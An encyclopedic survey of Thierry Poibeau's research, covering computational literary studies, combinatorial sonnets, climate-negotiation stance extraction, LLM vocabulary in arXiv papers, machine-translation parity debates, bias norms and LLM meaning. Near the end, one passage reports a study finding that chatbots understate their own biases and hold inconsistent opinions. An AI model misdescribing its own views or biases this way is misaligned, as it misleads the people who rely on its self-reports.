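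Another study concerned the canon, the authors whom schools and critics still treat as important. Barré, Poibeau and Jean-Baptiste Camps had already shown that a program could predict from the text alone whether a work was canonical, with 70–74% accuracy. Barré and Poibeau (2023), in *Beyond Canonicity*, then asked whether canonical authors contributed more to literary change. They described each novel in the *Chapitres* corpus by 3,850 numbers covering its topics, common words, settings and main characters. They compared it with the average for authors of the previous generation, so that a novelist born in 1930 faced those born between 1870 and 1900. The distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

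KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the novel's profile and Q is the older generation's, and the divergence is zero when the two are identical. If a novel divides its space equally between two topics and the older novels divided theirs 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

Canonical authors differed slightly more from their predecessors than forgotten ones did, and the gap was fairly stable across a century of birth dates. This counts against the idea that only conventional books become canonical. But the measure registers any difference, whether or not it influenced later writing. *Le Petit Prince* scores high partly because children's books are unlike most novels. Barré and Poibeau did not establish which features produced the gap. They also could not show that novelty helped the books survive, because they only compared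 books that are canonical now with books that are not.

### The dispute over computational criticism

In 2019 the literary scholar Nan Z. Da attacked work of this kind in the journal *Critical Inquiry*, arguing that its only solid results were obvious ones. McGillivray, Poibeau and Ruiz Fabo defended computational methods in their 2020 article, but agreed with Da that researchers need to use the tools better. They proposed that every paper in the area include robustness checks, such as repeating an analysis with different settings.

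Da's first complaint applies to some of the detective study, because readers could already tell without a computer that detectives ask questions. The serialization study is stronger. Its answer was not obvious, since critics had disagreed about whether serial novels revolved around a superhuman hero or scattered attention over many characters. The researchers also varied the number of characters and tried twelve ways of grouping the authors. Serial authors concentrated attention on characters less every time, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of the twelve groupings. The main remaining doubt concerns the coreference program.

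In reply to Da and other critics, Barrett (2025) argues in *Unjust Readings* that they rely on an unexamined idea of literary interpretation, and that the advice to "just read" hides how much more than reading is involved. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks counting has no place in criticism, but it does not address Da's statistical objections, which have to be answered study by study.

### Sonnets from interchangeable lines

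Poibeau's group has also used text analysis to make something. In 1961 Raymond Queneau published *Cent mille milliards de poèmes*, ten sonnets whose lines the reader can swap. All ten use the same rhymes in the same places. Broken Pencil's *Queneau* gives the example of *gâteaux* and *escargots*, which end the second lines of the fourth and ninth poems, so either line can replace the other. Each of the 14 lines can come from any of the ten poems, which gives 10¹⁴ possible sonnets, the hundred thousand billion of the title.

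In *Sonnet Combinatorics with OuPoCo*, Poibeau, Maignant and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to nineteenth-century French sonnets. According to *OuPoCo, the combinatorial poetry workbench (L’ouvroir de poésie combinatoire)* (2020), a conference paper on the project, Queneau's book was still in copyright and offered only ten poems. The older sonnets were free to use, but they were not written to be combined and differ in metre and rhyme.

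The program therefore has to analyse the poems before it can combine them. If it starts with a twelve-syllable line ending in *rivage*, it must find another line with the same metre and final sound, and work out where in the sonnet that rhyme belongs. Even counting syllables takes some care in French verse, because a final *e* counts before a consonant but not before a vowel or at the end of the line. Lines that match in metre and rhyme may still not make sense together. For example, if a poet runs a sentence over three lines, a replacement for the second may not continue it.

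The group offered the results through a website, a Twitter bot and a purpose-built device called the *Boîte à poésie* ("poetry box"). In *Exploring Combinatorial Methods to Produce Sonnets*, Grunspan and Ghedini describe the project as a chance to work with artists and reach a new audience. The stated aim was to interest people in poetry again. Oupoco does not write its own lines, so it has little bearing on whether machines can be creative.

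### Who supports what in climate talks

Social scientists often map a debate by counting which words occur together. Ruiz Fabo, Plancq and Poibeau (2016), in *More than Word Cooccurrence*, found this insufficient for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which summarises each day of the international climate summits. According to one sentence in the bulletin, the EU, with New Zealand "and opposed by China, Malaysia and Bhutan", supported a wider definition of reforestation. A co-occurrence count would link all five to the proposal in the same way, although two supported it and three opposed it.

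Their program starts with semantic role labelling, which identifies who performs an action and what the action concerns. It looks for verbs and nouns from a list of words for supporting, opposing or reporting something. In the example, "supported" has the EU and New Zealand as its agents and the new definition as its content. A special rule for "opposed by" gives the next three countries the same content with the verb negated. The program thus produces five records, two of support and three of opposition.

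Other rules deal with the writing habits of the *Bulletin*. Its writers may express support with a noun, as in "a proposal by the G-77/China". They also call a country "he" or "she", depending on the delegate who spoke, so the program has to let these pronouns refer to states.

A record counted as correct only if the actor, the verb or noun, and the negotiating point all matched the human answer exactly. The F-measure was 0.69 on 100 sentences, most chosen for their difficulty. It was 0.72 on 283 sentences about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the rules also worked on text other than the summit reports. About two thirds of the errors in the first test concerned only the negotiating point, which is often the hardest part to delimit.

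Ruiz Fabo also watched three experts use the system. Two had published research on the *Bulletin* and the third worked for the organisation that produces it. They found statements by groups they had no data on, including organisations concerned with gender and with indigenous peoples. They also noticed that the system handled "express concern" badly, because the noun rather than the verb conveys the attitude. Three people are a small sample, but their comments show what the system is good for better than the F-measure does. Its data cover only what the *Bulletin*'s writers chose to report, so a country may have made statements that do not appear there.

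### Scientific papers

Poibeau has also studied his own field as a text collection. *Reconstructing the Semantic Landscape of Natural Language Processing* (Omodei, Cointet and Poibeau, 2014) traces the field's development and its most active areas, using about 12,000 computational linguistics papers from 1985 to 2008. Omodei and colleagues extracted keywords with a mixture of linguistic patterns and statistics, and built one network of co-authors and another of the field's concepts. They also proposed a model of how the two networks influence each other. Researchers may work together because they share a subject, or take up a subject because a co-author works on it. The two cases look the same at any one moment, so following the networks over time helps to tell them apart.

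In *Beyond Via* (2026), Geng, Dong and Poibeau used word counts from papers on arXiv, a repository where researchers post their work, to estimate how far LLMs have changed academic writing. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2015 to 2021 and extended it to early 2026 to estimate how common the word would have been without LLMs. They also had GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using a short and a long instruction, to learn which words each model tends to use.

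Suppose there were only one model and it used a certain word twice as often as people do. If a share η of abstracts came from the model, the word's frequency would be (1 − η) + 2η times the expected level, so a frequency of 1.3 times that level would imply a share of 30%. The actual calculation uses 2,741 words and finds the mixture of human and model writing that best fits them all.

The estimated share is close to zero before October 2022, as expected, because ChatGPT was not yet available. It then grows, and the part resembling GPT-3.5 rises and later falls as newer models replace it. The researchers plot these estimates as curves and give no single percentage. The curves depend on the words chosen, and a version based on 126 very common words fluctuates more. Changes in individual words are easier to see. "Via" and "beyond" have become markedly more common in titles since 2025, while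 "the" and "of" have declined in abstracts. Newer models use "delve", once typical of ChatGPT, less often.

Geng, Dong and Poibeau also tried classifiers that judge each abstract separately. The best one identified the correct source among seven possibilities 73% of the time. Roughly 20% or more of human abstracts were likely to be mistaken for LLM text, so counting the abstracts classified as LLM text would suggest heavy LLM use even in a year with none. Estimates based on word frequencies avoid this problem, but they rest on the assumption that vocabulary would otherwise have followed a linear trend. They also cannot distinguish researchers who had a model rewrite their abstract from those who picked up its vocabulary.

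## Arguments about machine translation and large language models

Poibeau has also written books and position papers that rest more on argument than on his own experiments. The earliest book, *Machine Translation* (MIT Press, 2017), is an introduction for general readers, which he updated in French as *Babel 2.0* (2019). Since 2023, most of this writing has been about LLMs.

### From rules to neural translation

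The English book came out a year after Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural one, so most of the history it covers concerns the two older approaches, rule-based and statistical translation.

In a rule-based system, linguists write a dictionary and a set of grammar rules for each pair of languages. To translate "the blue house" into French, the program looks up the words, moves the adjective after the noun and makes the article and adjective agree with the noun, which gives *la maison bleue*. But *belle* ("beautiful") goes before the noun, so it needs a separate rule, and a word such as "bank" needs rules for choosing between its meanings. Soon there are thousands of rules, and they interfere with one another. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and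 twice as expensive, and most American funding stopped.

From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM replaced the rules with counts from texts that existed in two languages, such as the debates of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability of f as its French translation. For *j'ai faim*, P(f | e) might be 0.5 for "I have hunger", which matches it word for word, and 0.2 for "I am hungry". If "I am hungry" is a hundred times more common in English, the system chooses it because its product is 40 times larger. Later versions translated short sequences of words instead of single words, which helped with idioms. They still often translated poorly when words that belong together stood far apart,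 such as the two halves of a German verb.

A neural system turns the whole sentence into vectors and produces the translation one word at a time, based on the source sentence and the words already produced. Most such systems use attention, which La Vie des idées (2026) describes as a way of weighing the importance of the words in a text, even distant ones. Researchers developed attention for translation before it became the basis of LLMs.

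### The dispute over human parity

By 2018 neural systems were good enough for their developers to compare them with human translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft defined parity using scores that bilingual people gave to machine and human translations. A machine reaches parity on a test if its scores show no statistically significant difference from the human ones. The researchers added that parity did not mean a translation without errors.

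Put like this, the claim is reasonable. Human translators make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with what they actually produce. But the definition has a statistical weakness, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose human translations are better by 2 points out of 100 on average, and the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of 30. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 30/√400 = 1.5, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, below the threshold of about 2 for significance. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.6 and the same gap is 3.3 standard errors, so only the smaller test would lead to a claim of parity.

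Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found more specific problems with the Microsoft result. Some of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations, which tend to be simpler than original writing. When the researchers used only sentences first written in Chinese, they found evidence against parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. The third problem was context, because Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and a rater who sees one sentence alone may not notice that the machine has written "he" for a woman named two sentences earlier.

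The next claims that machines had matched or surpassed human translators came from the news translation task at WMT 2019, an annual competition. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated the evaluation for three translation directions with more context and more proficient evaluators. He rejected every claim except that of parity from English into German, which held up under the stricter test.

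In his 2022 paper on "human parity" and "super human performance", Poibeau objects mainly to the terms themselves, so better tests would not have settled the matter for him. He accepts that systems have matched people in some evaluations, but only for very few languages, very specific types of document and very literal translations. Human translation, he argues, involves much more than automatic systems do. A translator may have to replace a pun, keep a character's way of speaking consistent over 300 pages, or ask the client what an ambiguous clause in a contract means. Scores for separate news sentences measure none of this, yet a headline about "human parity" suggests that the machine can do the whole job. Poibeau sees such publicity as an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. He wants human abilities to be better assessed, and he does not think that replacing people with machines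 is a desirable goal.

The objection to the terms is convincing. Hassan and colleagues limited their definition to a test set, but few people who hear "human parity" will know about that limit. The argument against replacement needs more support. Many of the texts that machines translate, such as product reviews or foreign news, would usually go untranslated otherwise, because nobody would have paid a translator to work on them.

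Poibeau's three factual limits date from before ChatGPT, and some have held up better than others. Translation is now one of many tasks an LLM can do. The publisher's presentation of his latest book, *Les mots sans les choses* (Éditions Rue d'Ulm, 2026), lists it first among the activities now within reach of these models and describes their texts as sometimes indistinguishable from human ones. Users can now get more than a literal translation by asking for a freer version or describing the intended readers. The same model also handles many languages and kinds of document, though it has learned from far less text in a language such as Komi than in French. Anyone claiming that machine translation matches human translation still has to specify the languages, the texts and the judges.

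### Bias and the choice of a norm

Poibeau's writing on bias also deals with the difficulty of choosing a standard. In a 2023 position paper on bias in language models, Romane Gallienne and Poibeau used GPT-type models for French to show how easily a well-chosen prompt leads to stereotyped or otherwise problematic text. They see some good in correcting the models but argue that correction is not neutral, because it requires deciding what to correct, who has the right to decide, and which norm the result should meet. They conclude that these are above all social questions, and that the answers depend on how people will use the application.

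In French, for example, a writer usually has to choose between the masculine *infirmier* and the feminine *infirmière* for a nurse. Suppose a model nearly always chooses the feminine. Its developers could leave it alone, because it reflects the texts it learned from. They could adjust it to match the proportion of women in the profession, which is high, or make it choose each form half the time. Engineers can measure how close the model comes to any of these targets, but they can't determine by measurement which one to adopt. An employment agency and a novelist might reasonably want different ones.

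Other researchers have reached a similar view by trying to define bias. According to *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), an agreed definition is surprisingly hard to find in this field. In the paper, bias is harmful to the extent that a model's choices, such as which words to produce or what to recommend, come from using information in a way that violates a norm. A program that considers a patient's sex when it suggests a dose of medicine may be doing the right thing, while one that considers an applicant's sex when it suggests a salary is not, even though the statistical dependence could be equally strong in both.

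Gallienne and Poibeau's evidence is enough for their argument but would not support a stronger one. Examples obtained with carefully chosen prompts show that a model can produce stereotypes, but not how often ordinary users will see them. The norm is also not always open to debate. European law already forbids sex discrimination in pay and hiring, which gives the developers of a recruitment tool a standard to start from. The hard cases arise where the law sets no rule or countries disagree, and a model with users worldwide will raise many of them. Poibeau returned to the subject in a 2024 paper on bias, subjectivity and norm.

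### Sense without reference

Ubiquity Press published *Understanding Conversational AI*, an open-access book of about 270 pages, in December 2025. Its first part is titled "Sense without reference", using terms from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. An expression can also have a sense but no reference. Frege's example was the name Odysseus, which readers understand even if no such man existed.

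Applied to LLMs, the idea is that a model learns how words relate to each other but not how they relate to things. It may have learned from millions of sentences that Lisbon is a port and the capital of Portugal, without any experience of the city. The title *Les mots sans les choses* ("Words Without Things") expresses the same idea, and an earlier presentation by Éditions Rue d'Ulm describes LLM texts as coherent and plausible but not directly anchored in the world. Some of Poibeau's experimental work fits this idea, such as the finding that Italian models ignored negation even when this led to a contradiction.

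Several philosophers nevertheless think that the names in a model's output do refer. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* relies on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers because of its history. Somebody names a child Aristotle, and the name passes from speaker to speaker for more than two thousand years. A student who knows only that Aristotle was "some Greek" still refers to him, because the student learned the name through that chain of speakers. On Koch's account, the people who wrote the training texts connect the model to the chain in the same way. The model's lack of direct contact with Aristotle would then not prevent it from referring to him, since no living person has had such contact either.

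The weak point is intention, because in Kripke's account each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. They also reject the reply that deference to other speakers could replace those intentions. Their conclusion that LLM output has no literal meaning at all goes further than Poibeau's phrase.

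There are positions in between. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that human chains of communication extend to the model, but accepts that the model's sentences can be true or false because of what its designers intended it to do. According to the same article, the alternative is that all the meaning in a chatbot's answer comes from the observer, as with the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation in New Hampshire in which people saw a face and Daniel Webster read a message from God.

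Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with a view closer to Poibeau's, which they call "bibliotechnism". On this view, an LLM is a cultural technology like a printing press or a photocopier, which passes on information without creating any. New sentences don't refute this view, because their meaning can derive from the human texts the model was trained on. New names are harder to explain. If a model invents a name for something nobody has named before, the name can't inherit its reference from earlier human use. The easiest explanation is that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald note that some theories of mind would allow this even for very simple systems, without claiming that those systems are conscious.

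"Sense without reference" is therefore too strong as a general statement about the words in LLM texts. When a chatbot gives the wrong birthplace for Marie Curie, people call the answer false, which is hard to make sense of unless the name refers to her. Poibeau's publisher also warns of "hallucinations" that users take for the truth, and sentences can only be mistaken for the truth if they are about something. The narrower claim that models learn how words are used without direct contact with things is easier to defend, though it fits models trained only on text better than recent systems that also process images and search the web.

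### Reasoning, judgment and the risks of anthropomorphism

The second part of *Understanding Conversational AI* is about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them. According to the contents list, its three chapters cover reasoning and consciousness, creativity, and "moral reasoning and synthetic judgment". Poibeau chose cautious verbs in a message announcing the book to colleagues, writing that LLMs "simulate reasoning" and increasingly take part in translation, writing and evaluation.

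Poibeau (2024) pointed out in a May blog post, *Why is ChatGPT so Bad at Math?*, that GPT-3.5 and even GPT-4 almost always failed to multiply four- or five-digit numbers correctly, although their answers were roughly the right size. He cited *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 conference paper on how such models handle tasks with many steps that depend on one another.

Multiplication shows the difficulty. In 4,327 × 5,896 = 25,511,992, rounding both numbers gives the approximate size, 24 million, and 7 × 6 = 42 gives the last digit. The digits in between depend on 16 small products and the carrying. A model that writes the answer directly from left to right has to produce the first digits before it has worked out the rest. Errors also accumulate. If each of the 16 products had a 95% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 44% of the time. Familiar patterns from the training texts help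 with the size and the last digit but much less with the middle digits.

The post describes only the models of its time. Later systems write out intermediate steps or pass the sum to a calculator program, and they can do far more than arithmetic. As early as July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new to the models, which wrote full proofs in ordinary language.

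In 2024, "simulate" could mean that the model imitated the look of a calculation and got the wrong result. But a correct proof of an unfamiliar Olympiad problem does what a human contestant's proof does. Anyone who still calls the process a simulation must mean something else, such as that the model lacks understanding or consciousness. That view may be defensible, but mistakes in multiplication no longer support it.

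The warning about anthropomorphism is stronger for moral judgments, which nobody can mark right or wrong as judges mark a proof. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) suggests that chatbots do not have settled views that they can report, though people who ask for their opinions may assume they do. The researchers questioned LLMs on controversial and personal topics and found that the models often favoured progressive and collectivist positions. Newer versions took stronger stances but were less consistent, and extra reasoning or self-reflection did little to improve neutrality or consistency. Models also tended to understate their biases. An LLM had written the questions, only in English, and no experts had checked them for balance, so the results are better for comparing models than for placing a model on a political scale. They are still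 a good reason not to treat a model's description of its values as a person's testimony.

### Disinformation, detection and regulation

The book's last part moves from the models to their effects on society, with chapters on bias and politics, false information and trust, and "ethics at scale". Scale matters even for ordinary faults, because a model that marks one style of writing too harshly could affect every school that uses it, while a teacher with the same tendency affects one class. *Understanding Conversational AI* (Poibeau, 2025) also discusses "platform enclosure" and the politics of LLMs. The French book adds the cost of developing systems that people still imagine as immaterial.

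The chapter on trust distinguishes disinformation from misinformation in its title. Disinformation usually means false information intended to mislead, and misinformation means false information without that intent. An LLM that invents a court case produces misinformation unless someone is using it to deceive. Critical reading helps people catch an invented fact, but it is less useful against a disinformation campaign that fills a website with thousands of plausible comments.

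Labelling machine-written text could solve part of the problem only if there were a way to recognise such text. In their 2025 paper on detectability, Mingmeng Geng and Poibeau ask what counts as "LLM-generated text". A student may write an essay and have a model correct the grammar, or have a model write it and then change every second sentence. Another may write in French and have a model translate the essay. A detector cannot correctly classify these essays as "human" or "machine" until somebody decides where to draw the line, much as a bias cannot be corrected until somebody has chosen a norm.

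Even with an agreed definition, a detector's good average score can mislead. Suppose LLMs wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 machine-written essays and 45 human-written ones, so a third of the accused students are innocent. Such a tool can give a teacher a reason to talk to a student, but its result is not enough to justify punishment.

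Poibeau's position on regulation is general. Éditions Rue d'Ulm, the publisher of the French book, says that if people must live with AI, new normative frameworks have to surround its use, and that the book explains how. Such frameworks can include professional codes and school rules as well as laws. The publisher also places Poibeau between "sometimes excessive" promises and "sometimes hasty" criticism, and says rigorous evaluation is the first need. An afterword discusses teaching, translation and journalism, three fields in which such rules would apply. The dangers mentioned in the English book's nine chapter titles are bias, disinformation, loss of trust and the mistake of treating a program as a person, not catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI.

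The book has also reached readers outside universities. *Exploring conversational AI and poetry but not as we know it*, an April 2026 column on QOSHE, opens with the question of what the models behind conversational AI really know. The question and the next lines come almost unchanged from the publisher's description, so the column is better evidence of the book's publicity than of its critical reception.
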